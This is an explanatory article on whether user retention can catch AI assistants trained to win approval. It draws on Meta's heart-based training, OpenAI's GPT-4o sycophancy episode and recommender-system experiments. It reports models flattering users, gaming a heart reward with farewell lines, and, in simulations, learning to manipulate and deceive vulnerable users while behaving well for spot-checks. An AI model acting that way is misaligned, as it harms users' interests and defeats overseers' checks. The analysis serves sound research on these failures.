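# Can user retention check an AI assistant that has learned to seek approval?

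## Approval, return and what each is meant to measure

Companies improve AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Meta AI partly by watching how users react. The quickest reaction to collect is approval, a user's immediate judgement of an answer, such as a thumbs-up, a heart or a choice between two answers shown side by side. A known weakness of approval is that people tend to like answers that agree with them or praise them, even when those answers are wrong. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it habitually agrees with, validates or flatters users more than the facts or the users' interests warrant. A model can learn this habit from approval data without anyone intending it.

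User retention, a slower measure than approval, records whether a person comes back to the product after a day, a week or a month. OpenAI and Meta both track it, and OpenAI has publicly cited it as a sign that its assistant is useful. Retention could reveal problems that approval misses if people stop using an assistant that flatters them but fails them, but not if the flattery itself brings them back.

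### How a company trains an assistant and picks a version

An assistant begins as a base model, which has learned to predict text from a very large collection of text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two further stages of training. The company first trains the base model on examples of ideal responses, some written by people and some by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to a prompt, the company's system rates them, and an update makes responses like the higher-rated ones more likely. The ratings come from reward signals, which are scores that training pushes a model to increase. OpenAI uses several of these at once. Some concern whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, and another concerns whether users like it. The choice of signals and the weight on each shape the model's final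 behaviour.

For years the ratings came mainly from hired annotators who followed written guidelines. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta added feedback from ordinary users. People chatting with Meta AI can press on a response to leave a heart, and they do so for about one message in a thousand. The researchers took a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a second model to predict how likely a response was to receive one. They used this prediction as a reward signal, and trained three versions of an assistant that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts (0, 0.1 or 0.3). The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3.

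Meta ran an A/B test of the three versions, giving each to a randomly chosen group of users and comparing what the groups did. The middle version drew 9.7% more hearts than the baseline and the strongest drew 28% more. Scores for helpfulness fell as the weight on hearts went up. When the researchers optimized too strongly for hearts, the model began ending its messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", which drew hearts but didn't help users. A heart is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure. The farewell lines are a small, clear case of capture, which means raising a proxy without raising what it stands for.

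Training usually yields several candidate versions of a model, and the company has to choose which to release. As of spring 2025, OpenAI put candidates through automated tests, safety checks and hands-on trials by staff, then ran an A/B test on a small number of users. In the A/B test, it looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns". So approval can count twice, first as a reward during training and again in the choice of which version to release.

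Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Some staff found this odd. By April 2025, the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for judging updates.

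Return is hard to use as a reward signal because a reward has to attach to a particular response, and a person who comes back on Thursday may have read forty responses on Wednesday. Han and colleagues list next-day return among the signals a company could train on, but warn that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports an attempt to train on a forecast of return. The forecast differed little between candidate replies, and training on it directly moved predicted retention less than half as far as training on a blend of more frequent signals.

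Retention can still influence training indirectly, by helping developers choose which kind of approval to train on. Meta's researchers made that choice partly by looking at which users stayed. They counted a user as retained if the person was active between days 8 and 14 after first using Meta AI, and compared retention with first-day feedback, adjusting for how many prompts people had sent and how many images they had requested. A rise of ten percentage points in a user's ratio of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The same rise was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. These effects are modest. If half of users would otherwise stay, 8% higher odds means that just under 52% do.

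The result has several possible explanations. People may give hearts and come back because the answers are good, or because they are warm. Cheerful users may also do both, whatever the answers are like. Han and colleagues note that hearts cluster in personal writing, recommendations and conversations in which people bond with the AI. If a company picks its approval signal because it correlates with retention, retention also loses some of its value as an independent check on that signal.

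Choosing between versions of a model also works as a kind of training if a company does it often enough. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 successive versions of conversational models built at Meta between January 2024 and April 2025, with engagement in A/B tests as one measure of progress. Over such a series, traits that raise the metric used to choose versions will tend to build up, even if that metric isn't part of any reward signal.

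### Engagement, retention and benefit

Engagement means how much a person uses a product while in it, in minutes, messages or clicks. Retention concerns only whether the person comes back. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) gives a formal version for recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts, videos or results a person sees, and it carries over to assistants without trouble. In slightly simplified form:

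R(u, t) is 1 if user u returns and takes any action within a time window Δ after time t, and 0 otherwise.

The retention rate is the average of R over all users. It is called next-day retention when Δ is one day, weekly retention when Δ is seven days, and monthly retention when Δ is thirty days. Companies define the window differently, which affects who counts as retained. Someone who opens the app on days 2, 5 and 20 is retained under a plain thirty-day rule but not under Meta's rule, because Meta's window runs from day 8 to day 14.

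R has only two values, so it doesn't record how long the visit lasted or why the person made it. Engagement also includes length of visit, so retention should be kept separate from it, though not everyone does this. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think*, a February 2026 statement on why Claude would carry no advertising, groups time spent and frequency of return under engagement and warns that neither is necessarily aligned with being helpful. Anthropic suggests that the most useful conversation might be a short one that leaves the user with nothing further to ask.

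Benefit is how much better off the user is for having used the product. Server logs don't record it, so each study has to state a standard, such as money, health, loneliness or a passed exam.

Suppose Ruth, who runs a bakery, asks an assistant whether she can afford a second shop. The assistant points out that her plan leaves out the deposit and a second baker's wages. Ruth is a little annoyed and leaves no rating, but she drops the idea. She has no reason to open the app again for seven weeks. Her engagement is low, at six minutes, and her next-day, weekly and monthly retention are all zero, even though the conversation helped her keep her savings.

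Now suppose the assistant calls the plan inspired. Ruth gives it a thumbs-up and comes back most evenings for a month to talk over names and paint colours. She signs a lease, and in the spring the money runs out. By every measure of usage she was an ideal customer, and by the standard of her bank balance the product did her serious harm. (By another standard, such as how much she enjoyed that month, it may have done her good, which is why the standard needs stating.)

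Engagement and retention can also diverge. Ruth might spend three hours in one evening getting contradictory answers and never come back, which is high engagement with no retention. Or the assistant might find the flaw in the plan and impress Ruth enough that she starts bringing it her accounts for ten minutes every Friday. Her engagement would then be low, but her weekly retention would be perfect and she would be benefiting from the assistant.

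### The case for watching return, and the objection

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for than about time spent or clicks. It added that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. It also said that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

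Return may reveal problems that approval misses because it comes later. Users usually approve an answer after reading it but before acting on it, whereas they can decide whether to return based on what they have found out since. Suppose someone asks for a spreadsheet formula, gets a neat and confident one, and gives it a thumbs-up. Two hours later, the totals are wrong. The thumbs-up stays in the data, but the next time this person needs a formula, they ask a different assistant.

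Return also covers every user, since each one either comes back or doesn't. When only one message in a thousand gets a heart, the people who leave hearts may be very different from other users. Where return involves paying, it also costs the user money, while tapping a heart is free. OpenAI relies on this last point when it argues that people whom ChatGPT truly helps will want it to do more for them and will subscribe long term, so the company's interests align with theirs.

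Return can correct approval only where the two measures go wrong for different reasons, so how widely the argument applies depends on whether users discover the assistant's failures. They have to notice the failure, trace it to the assistant and have an alternative. All of this is likely with a spreadsheet formula, but much less likely with advice about a quarrel or a business plan, because the bad result may come late or look like bad luck. Ruth's shop, for example, fails in the spring, months after her perfect month of retention went into the figures.

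Companies also value return for its own sake. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an internal OpenAI memo in October 2025 set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. Three months later, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI repeated that it does not optimize for time spent, but it made no similar promise about return. Return may still be a good measure of usefulness, but a company that measures it also has a reason to raise it whether or not the assistant becomes more useful.

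The main objection predates the August statement. In late April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that users had found absurdly flattering. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" instead. Joe Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research group, replied that long-term satisfaction would correlate with addiction. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning at length. It argues that people's choices reflect their values together with impulse, social pressure, passing fads and addiction, and that the record of choices doesn't show which is which. A user's wish for meaningful connection reaches a recommender system as "engagement metrics" and the company as "daily active users", by which point the wish itself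 has been lost. Economists have tried to repair the record by leaving out choices made under conditions such as addiction, but deciding which conditions to exclude requires a judgement about what is good for people, which the choices cannot supply. On this view, watching users for a month instead of a minute produces a longer record that still mixes their values with these other influences.

Edelman spoke of addiction, but the objection only requires that people enjoy being agreed with and go back to things they enjoy. It doesn't imply that most users return for this reason. Someone who opens an assistant every morning to fix code probably does so because the code gets fixed. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its assistant to behave, distinguishes returning out of compulsion from returning as people do to a trusted friend, because the friend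 adds something to their lives. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. The distinction is sensible, but R can't capture it because R is 1 whichever motive brings the user back.

One result suggests that the worry is more than theoretical. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, the work on predicted return, also trained a model to seek only the user's agreement. That model achieved 95% of the gain in predicted retention that the full blend of signals produced. Training on signals of therapeutic progress increased both users' negative feelings and their insight into themselves, but barely changed predicted retention. These retention figures are a model's forecasts, so they reflect what that model has learned to associate with return, and people may behave differently. To settle whether behavior that wins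 approval without benefiting users also brings them back, studies need to vary how much an assistant flatters, observe whether people return, and separately measure whether they are better off.

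## When a second measure corrects the first, and when it repeats its error

Whether return can correct approval depends mainly on how strongly people come back for things they like but gain nothing from. A small model makes this exact. Let b be the benefit that a version of an assistant gives its users. Let f be its empty appeal, meaning whatever makes people like its answers without leaving them better off, such as flattery. Suppose that

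approval = b + f

return = b + g·f

Benefit and empty appeal add equally to approval. Benefit also adds in full to return, but empty appeal adds g times its size. If g is 0, flattery never brings anyone back. If g is 1, flattery raises return as much as it raises ratings, and return is just approval measured later. People might also tire of flattery and leave, which would make g negative, or grow so attached to an assistant that g exceeds 1, which would make return a worse guide than approval.

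Suppose a company must choose between version P, which doesn't flatter, and version Q, which flatters a good deal and is less useful.

| Version | Benefit (b) | Empty appeal (f) | Approval | Return if g = 0.2 | Return if g = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Q | 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

A company that chooses by approval releases Q. A company that chooses by return releases P if g is 0.2 and Q if g is 0.8. Its choice switches at g = 0.4, where the two versions tie on return.

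More generally, let L be the benefit that users lose if the company releases Q instead of P, and let F be the empty appeal that Q adds. Q wins on approval when F is larger than L, and P wins on return when g·F is smaller than L. So return corrects approval only when

g·F < L < F

In the example, L is 0.4 and F is 1. If Q added the same appeal but users lost only 0.1, return would favour P only if g were below 0.1. Return is therefore better at detecting flattery that does a lot of damage than flattery that does a little.

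In one respect, the model makes return look like a better measure than it is, because it counts all of the benefit as showing up in return. Ruth, the baker, got good advice and had no reason to open the app for seven weeks. If only half of the benefit shows up, P scores 0.5 on return and Q scores 0.3 + g, so P scores higher only if g is below 0.2.

### Combining the two measures

Averaging approval and return reduces noise. A user may tap the wrong rating button or fail to come back because she is on holiday, but such accidents mostly cancel over many users and several measures. Flattery doesn't cancel, because it pushes both measures in the same direction. With g at 0.2, Q averages 1.2 and P averages 1, so the company releases Q, even though it would have rejected Q on return alone. To choose P, it would have to put more than three quarters of the weight on return. Testing on more users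 wouldn't help, because it reduces the noise but not the effect of flattery.

The same problem occurs with reward models, which are programs trained on people's preferences to score a model's answers. A model trained against one reward model tends to exploit that reward model's particular mistakes. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tried combining five reward models, each trained from scratch with a different random seed. In one test, they generated many summaries of each Reddit post and kept the highest-scoring one. They then used a larger reward model to check the results. The chosen summary scored higher than an ordinary one 85.3% of the time when it had been picked using a single reward model, and 90% of the time when it had been picked using five.

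The five reward models still had some mistakes in common. All of them overrated lists and long summaries, so averaging their scores did not correct those errors. When the researchers trained an assistant to be helpful according to the combined score, about half of its answers were lists, compared with roughly 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the human preference data. Models trained to summarize wrote summaries twice as long as before.

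Newer work gives little evidence that better and more varied judges share fewer errors than those reward models, which were small and learned from the same data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a question wrong, they are more likely to give the same wrong answer if they are accurate overall. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested leading models as judges of which of two answers was better. The correlation of errors averaged 0.42 between judges from different companies, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Google's Gemini.

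Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for how much averaging helps. If J judges make errors of equal variance σ², with an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the error in their mean score is

σ² · (1/J + ρ·(J − 1)/J)

When ρ is 0, this approaches zero as the panel grows. When ρ is 0.42, ten judges are equivalent to about two independent ones, and even the largest panel is equivalent to no more than 2.4.

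Afrin and Shihab also prove that an error shared by all the judges can't be detected from their scores alone. The b, f, g model shows why. With g at 0.8, Q scores 1.6 on approval and 1.4 on return. An analyst who knows g can solve the two equations to find that b is 0.6 and f is 1. An analyst who believes that g is 0 will take the same scores to mean that b is 1.4 and f is 0.2, and will conclude that Q is much better for users than P. Both readings fit the scores. To choose between them, the company needs an outside measure of benefit, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor. They suggest using two, because a single anchor's errors look exactly like an error that all the judges share. The two should work differently, as an exact check of correctness and a separate AI judge do.

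Agreement between approval and retention is therefore weak evidence that a version is good, but disagreement is a reason to investigate. Similarly, *Judging the Judges* (2026), which used panels of AI judges to train models, notes that a filter that discards the answers judges disagree on most may remove cases in which one judge correctly spotted a safety problem that the others missed.

### Harm that an average conceals

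A return rate is also an average over people, and g may differ greatly between them. Suppose half of all users come back in a given week, and an update makes no difference to 98% of users. The other 2% become dependent on the assistant in a way that harms them, and their return rate rises from 50% to 90%. The overall rate rises from 50% to 50.8%, which the company sees as a small success even though the whole increase comes from the users the update harmed.

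If the update instead drove that 2% away for good, the overall rate would fall by one percentage point. A rise of just over one point among everyone else would offset this.

Short tests can distort the average further. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. They warn that short tests include too many heavy users and may miss anyone who isn't active while the test runs. Breaking the figures down by group would help only if the company already knew which users were at risk.

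### How strongly empty appeal brings people back

Theorists disagree about g, and some would say that f barely exists. Economists infer what people want from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. By this argument, adults who have used an assistant for months know what it has done for them and could be spending the time elsewhere. If they like being agreed with and keep coming back for it, then agreement is part of what the product gives them. They can judge its worth better than a company or a researcher can, and anyone who overrules them has to replace their standard with another.

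Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that this inference fails even for a platform that cares only about its users' happiness. They describe a party guest who absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A kind host who assumes the guest is enjoying them and refills the bowl may make things worse, since the guest might have been hoping someone would take the chips away.

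Their model gives each user an impulsive side, which they call system 1, and a deliberate side, system 2, whose preferences count as the user's real ones. The user goes through a series of items, such as posts or videos. While the deliberate side is interested, each item is worth v to it on average, compared with W for doing something else. After each item there is a probability q that it is still interested. Once it has had enough, the user can leave only when the impulsive side lets go, and with probability p each item draws the user on to the next. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the moreishness of the content. On average,

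session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − p·W/(1 − p)

Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9. With no moreishness (p = 0), the user views ten items, for a net benefit of 10. If the platform raises p to 10/11, the session doubles to twenty items, but the last ten are unwanted and the net benefit falls to zero. If it instead raises q to 0.95, the session also doubles, and the net benefit doubles to 20. Because both changes produce twenty-item sessions, the platform can't tell from session length alone which one it has made.

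If p rises above 10/11, the user expects to lose by opening the app and quits altogether. A platform that can vary only moreishness and maximizes engagement therefore ends up at the point where users gain nothing.

Return rate does somewhat better than session length in this model, because the user's deliberate side decides whether to open the app. Users come back only if they expect the visit to be worthwhile. But a user who gains 10 from each visit and a user who gains 1 both come back, so return rate gives only a lower limit on benefit and can't rank versions that are above that limit. As moreishness grows, the return rate would stay high and then drop suddenly when people left.

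Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, make a stronger case for return. Working at Meta, they start from the same two sides but let the chance of a visit rise and fall with experience. They argue that carrying on scrolling is often impulsive, while continuing to come back over the long run is more likely to be deliberate. In their model each session leaves behind two pulls towards the next one, one from gratification and one from real benefit, and the pull of gratification fades faster. The rate at which a user returns at time t is

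λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁·e^(−β₁(t − t′)) + α₂β₂·e^(−β₂(t − t′))]

Here μ is a baseline rate, and the sum runs over all past sessions, each at time t′. α₁ and α₂ are the sizes of the pulls from gratification and benefit, respectively, and the β's set how fast each pull fades. Agarwal and colleagues prove that if the two pulls fade at different speeds and some further assumptions hold, a platform can work out both pulls from the timing of visits and a record of what the user saw.

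In most of their experiments β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1. Gratification then does four times as much as an equal amount of benefit to bring someone back straight after a session, but only a fifth as much one unit of time later. In the simpler model, g drops from 4 to 0.2 over that time and passes the critical value of 0.4 after about three quarters of a unit. A company comparing P with Q would need to look at slow returns rather than quick ones to choose correctly.

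The researchers tested the method only on data simulated from their own model, so the experiments show that it works if users behave as assumed. Recommending items by estimated benefit gave simulated users the most benefit possible, while recommending by engagement gave them much less once gratification and benefit diverged. When the researchers made the effects of gratification and benefit fade at the same rate, the method could no longer separate the two.

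The model also leaves out long-term addiction. Agarwal and colleagues accept that some people may keep returning to a platform that doesn't serve their goals, but they expect return visits to be a better guide than engagement overall. They also warn against simply maximizing the number of daily users, because a platform could do so by making each session gratifying enough to prompt the next. When someone visits every day, the pull of gratification doesn't have time to fade between sessions.

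The appeal of flattery may fade more slowly than that of clickbait. A misleading headline disappoints the reader within a minute, while someone told that a bad plan is brilliant may stay pleased for months. Psychologists also distinguish liking an experience from wanting to repeat it, and people can keep wanting to repeat an experience they no longer like.

Flattery causes a further difficulty for revealed preference because even a considered decision depends on what the person believes. Kleinberg and colleagues still judge benefit by people's own preferences, and someone who accepts their account of scrolling could treat a considered decision to keep paying for an assistant as good evidence of its value. But their model assumes that users estimate correctly how much a visit is worth to them. Ruth, with her plan for a second shop, misjudges this because the assistant's praise has convinced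 her that it is helping her business, so she deliberately returns each evening.

### When an early measure can stand in for a later outcome

Economists and medical statisticians have long faced a similar problem. A cancer trial may measure the size of tumours as an early substitute, or surrogate, for survival, which takes years to observe. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine several surrogates into one forecast. Researchers first use older data to learn how the surrogates predict the later outcome. They then run an experiment, record the surrogates, and compare the predicted outcomes of the two groups.

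The method worked well for a job-training experiment in California. Athey and colleagues set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and learned the forecasting rule from three other sites. Using only six quarters of data, their forecast came close to the programme's actual effect over nine years.

The method is sound only if three conditions hold. The first, unconfoundedness, is that nothing other than known characteristics influences both who gets the treatment and their outcomes. An A/B test meets this condition by assigning users at random.

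Surrogacy is harder to satisfy. Once researchers know a person's early measures and background, knowing which treatment the person received must not help them predict the later outcome. Return alone fails this condition whenever empty appeal brings people back. With g at 0.8, a return score of 1.4 could come from Q, whose benefit is 0.6, or from a version with no flattery and a benefit of 1.4. Approval would distinguish them, since Q scores 1.6 and the other version 1.4. Athey and colleagues recommend using several surrogates for this reason, and give the example of clickbait advertisements, which attract clicks without interesting anyone in the product. A sales forecast based on both clicks and time spent on the seller's website will have less error than one based on clicks alone.

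The remaining condition is comparability, which requires the early measures to predict the outcome in the new experiment just as they did in the older data. Suppose a company's earlier assistants never flattered anyone. In its records, approval, return and benefit all rise and fall together, so a rule learned from those records would estimate Q's benefit at between 1.4 and 1.6, when the true figure is 0.6. Using both approval and return doesn't help, because the records contain no cases where the two diverge.

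In a workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe, one participant gave an example of how this goes wrong. A company might notice that people who are active after 7 days tend to be active after 60, and start sending everyone a notification every seventh day. Activity on day 7 would go up, but it would no longer predict activity on day 60 as it did before. Many participants doubted that the conditions held on their own platforms.

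A hidden cause can affect both the early and the late measure. People with plenty of free time, for example, use a product heavily this week and are still using it next year, which makes heavy use look like a reason for staying. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that forecasts that ignore such causes can exaggerate long-term effects. A change may even raise short-term engagement but lower long-term retention, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. The link that Han and colleagues found at Meta between giving hearts and staying may also be due to a hidden cause.

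The data that go into a surrogate index can't show whether the three conditions hold. To find out, someone has to observe the later outcome in at least a few experiments. Companies can do this for revenue. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared forecasts with the revenue that customers had brought in after 18 months. After the first month of data, estimates based on the surrogate index were indistinguishable from the true effect. Targeting customers based on revenue from the first one to six months, without such an index, did not detectably improve on what the company was already doing. A company could check an assistant in the same way only if it also measured, months later, whether users were better off.

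### What happens when a company selects for return

So far, the company has only had to choose between existing versions. In practice, repeated A/B tests also shape the versions, as with Meta's 15 successive models. A company that keeps the changes that raise return is selecting for return. Even if the changes were random, the ones that survived would tend to be those that bring people back, much as in biological evolution. The procedure also resembles reinforcement learning in which an update receives a reward of 1 if it passes the test and 0 if it fails.

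An assistant could pass a retention check by becoming more useful, but that is hard. It could also bring people back by agreeing with their mistakes, hiding its ignorance so that they don't try a competitor, or explaining a little less each time so that they need another session.

Each test exerts only weak pressure, since the company learns at most one bit of information, whether to keep the change, while reinforcement learning scores response after response. But companies run many tests. Sigerson and colleagues estimate 10,000 to 100,000 or more a year for platforms with over ten million monthly users. Most of these probably have nothing to do with how a chatbot talks to people, but it wouldn't take many to do harm. Suppose g is 0.4, and each of ten updates adds 0.1 of empty appeal and removes 0.03 of benefit. Each update raises return by 0.01, so it passes. After all ten, return is up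 by 0.1 and benefit is down by 0.3.

Choosing from more candidates also makes errors worse. When a developer picks the highest-scoring of K answers, part of the winning score is probably error. Afrin and Shihab show that, leaving aside errors that affect every candidate equally, the expected exaggeration in that score is at most √(2v·ln K), where v describes the spread of the error that remains after averaging. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 raises this bound by only about 73%. But the bound assumes that the spread of the errors stays the same during the search, which may not hold if the search uses earlier scores to find where the judges are weak.

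Simulations suggest that training does find such weaknesses. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated shoppers, voters and social media users. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. A 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even when the researchers told the models to stay truthful. The audiences were artificial and the models were competing for sales, votes and engagement, so the results are weak evidence about the size of g in real people. They do suggest that if empty appeal raises a score, training on that score can greatly increase empty appeal while raising the score only modestly.

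*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognize and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A company that spot-checked random conversations would mostly see the good behaviour. If the manipulated users also came back more often, the company's return rate would go up.

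## What search engines and recommender systems learned about return rates

Search engines and social media platforms had to choose between quick measures and slow ones long before AI assistants existed. They have run many thousands of A/B tests, a few lasting years. In several cases, a change that looked good at first reduced use in the long run, so a company could have caught the mistake by waiting to see whether users came back. Other experiments found that many people keep going back to products they would like to use less, which a company can't tell from return rates.

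### The Bing bug

In the early 2010s, the two main long-term goals of Microsoft's search engine, Bing, were a bigger share of all web searches and more revenue per search. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a test in which a bug gave some users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user rose by more than 30%. People whose first search failed had to search again, and they clicked on more ads because the ads were now more relevant than the results beside them. If Bing had judged changes by these two figures alone, it would have had a reason to make its results worse.

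To find a better measure, the researchers split the number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

Bing made sessions per user, a count of visits, a key part of how it judged experiments, reasoning that satisfied users come back more often. A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users can't be a measure of success in an A/B test, because the company decides how many go into each group. Queries per session are ambiguous, because people may search more when they are struggling and less when they find the answer quickly or give up.

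Suppose a typical user makes 10 visits a month, with 2 queries per visit. A bug cuts visits to 9.8 and raises queries per visit to 2.25. Total queries go up by about 10%, even though users visit 2% less often.

Kohavi and colleagues don't give the change in sessions per user during the bug, so the case shows that queries and revenue failed as metrics, but not that return rates would have worked. They report that after a bug that gave users a very bad experience, the affected group's figures had not fully recovered three months later, which suggests that bad experiences can change people's habits for a long time.

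The researchers would have preferred to count tasks instead of sessions, but they had no good way to identify tasks. Someone who looks up a recipe, a train time and a phone number in ten minutes completes three tasks in one session. Planning a holiday over three evenings is a single task but counts as three sessions, so a search engine that made holiday planning slower could score better on sessions per user.

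Return is also hard to measure precisely. Running most A/B tests for longer brings in more users and narrows the uncertainty around the result. With sessions per user, the uncertainty hardly narrows, because differences between users grow faster than the average, which cancels the benefit of having more users. In Bing's data, the ratio that determines this uncertainty changed by less than 10% over 31 days. To detect a small fall in return, a company has to put more users into the test each day, which is easy for Bing but not for a start-up.

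### Clickbait, quality and slow effects

The fullest public account of what platforms have learned is *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, by Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024). They held a one-day workshop with 18 people, most of them from seven large platforms, and checked the group's conclusions against published papers and leaked documents.

The workshop's participants had strong evidence that people return more when a platform ranks posts by predicted engagement than when it shows the newest first. Several platforms had kept some users on a chronological feed for months or years, and those users spent much less time on the platform and came back less. In a three-month experiment in 2020, a roughly chronological feed cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. So for the biggest choice a platform makes about its feed, the option that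 increases engagement also increases return rates. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ranking by engagement, though, because the ranked feeds also used many other signals, including measures of quality.

A quality signal is a score that a platform gives to a post or video regardless of who is viewing it, such as a prediction that it is clickbait or spam. Many participants had found that quality tends to fall as predicted engagement rises, especially for posts about politics and health. A platform that weights quality therefore loses some engagement, at least at first. Most platforms weight it anyway, and participants generally believed that many kinds of quality signal increase retention in the long run.

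The public evidence for this belief is a few experiments whose early and late effects had opposite signs. Linden (2012), who had worked at Amazon, gives a similar example from online shopping.

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removes some quality signals for a random group of users | After one month, posts viewed up by about 0.4% | After two years, lower overall activity |
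| YouTube demotes "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | After three weeks, watch time down by 0.5% | After three months, watch time above that of a comparison group |
| YouTube starts to reward watch time as well as clicks | Fewer clicks | Higher retention |
| Amazon shows pop-up ads | Higher revenue | Lower revenue and less happy customers |

Facebook's signals against clickbait and against pages built mainly to carry ads made the biggest difference. In the previous section's model, clickbait has a high g at first, but g falls as people learn what to expect. Agarwal and colleagues made a similar assumption about gratification.

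According to Cunningham and colleagues, platforms usually decide whether to launch a feature after a test of one or two weeks. Tests that short would probably have led Facebook to drop its quality signals and YouTube to keep promoting tabloid videos. At Amazon, the pop-up ads stayed up for months before anyone could show they were doing harm.

At Bing, by contrast, Kohavi and colleagues looked for experiments in which a clear early result turned into a clear opposite result as users got used to the change, and found none. They concluded that extending a test that was clearly negative after two weeks had little value. YouTube's test was negative after three. Both accounts may be right, because a search user finds out within seconds whether a result is any good, while a regular viewer may need months to get bored with tabloid videos. How long a company needs to run a test would then depend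 on how long its users take to discover a particular fault.

The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The late results for Facebook's quality signals and YouTube's tabloid videos were reported in books, without the detail of a published experiment. They also concern activity and watch time, which fall if people stop visiting but can also fall for other reasons, such as shorter visits. Only the change to YouTube's use of clicks has a reported effect on retention itself.

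Platforms can also raise return rates without changing the product, by sending notifications. Instagram used to favour the notifications that people were most likely to tap. Meta (2022) describes replacing this approach with a model that estimated how much additional activity each notification would cause. Instagram then sent substantially fewer notifications and saw no decline in engagement, presumably because many of the people who had been tapping would have opened the app anyway. Any feature that loyal users like, including an assistant's friendly tone, could likewise be wrongly credited with visits that would have happened without it.

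Some platforms ask users about particular posts, with questions such as "Is this post worth your time?" Few people answer, so the platform trains a model to predict what everyone else would have said. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used such surveys. One reported that its predictions typically correlated with real answers at only about 0.2. Several had found at least one survey whose predicted answers were associated with long-term retention, but other surveys showed no such association. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on whether predicted survey answers track retention.

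### Twitter's ranking and what users said they wanted

The clickbait experiments compared early use with later use, but they didn't measure whether the people who kept coming back wanted what they were getting. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) surveyed 806 Twitter users on that question in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The user then saw all of these in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

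Users preferred the ranked tweets by only 0.06 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much answers vary, and researchers conventionally call a difference of 0.2 small.) Among political tweets, they preferred the unranked ones by 0.18. A separate study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed for years saw about 38% fewer tweets a day than other users. Ranking by engagement greatly increased how much people used Twitter but barely changed how much they wanted the tweets it showed them.

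The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to the other political side, by 0.24. They left readers feeling angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also slightly happier. This surprised the researchers, who had expected mostly pleasant feelings because platforms test their rankings for retention and people would presumably come back for things that made them feel good.

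Milli and colleagues didn't measure return rates, so they can't say whether the users who disliked the political tweets later used Twitter less. They also asked about each tweet at a single moment, but a person might dislike most of a feed and still value it for one piece of news a day. Their participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall.

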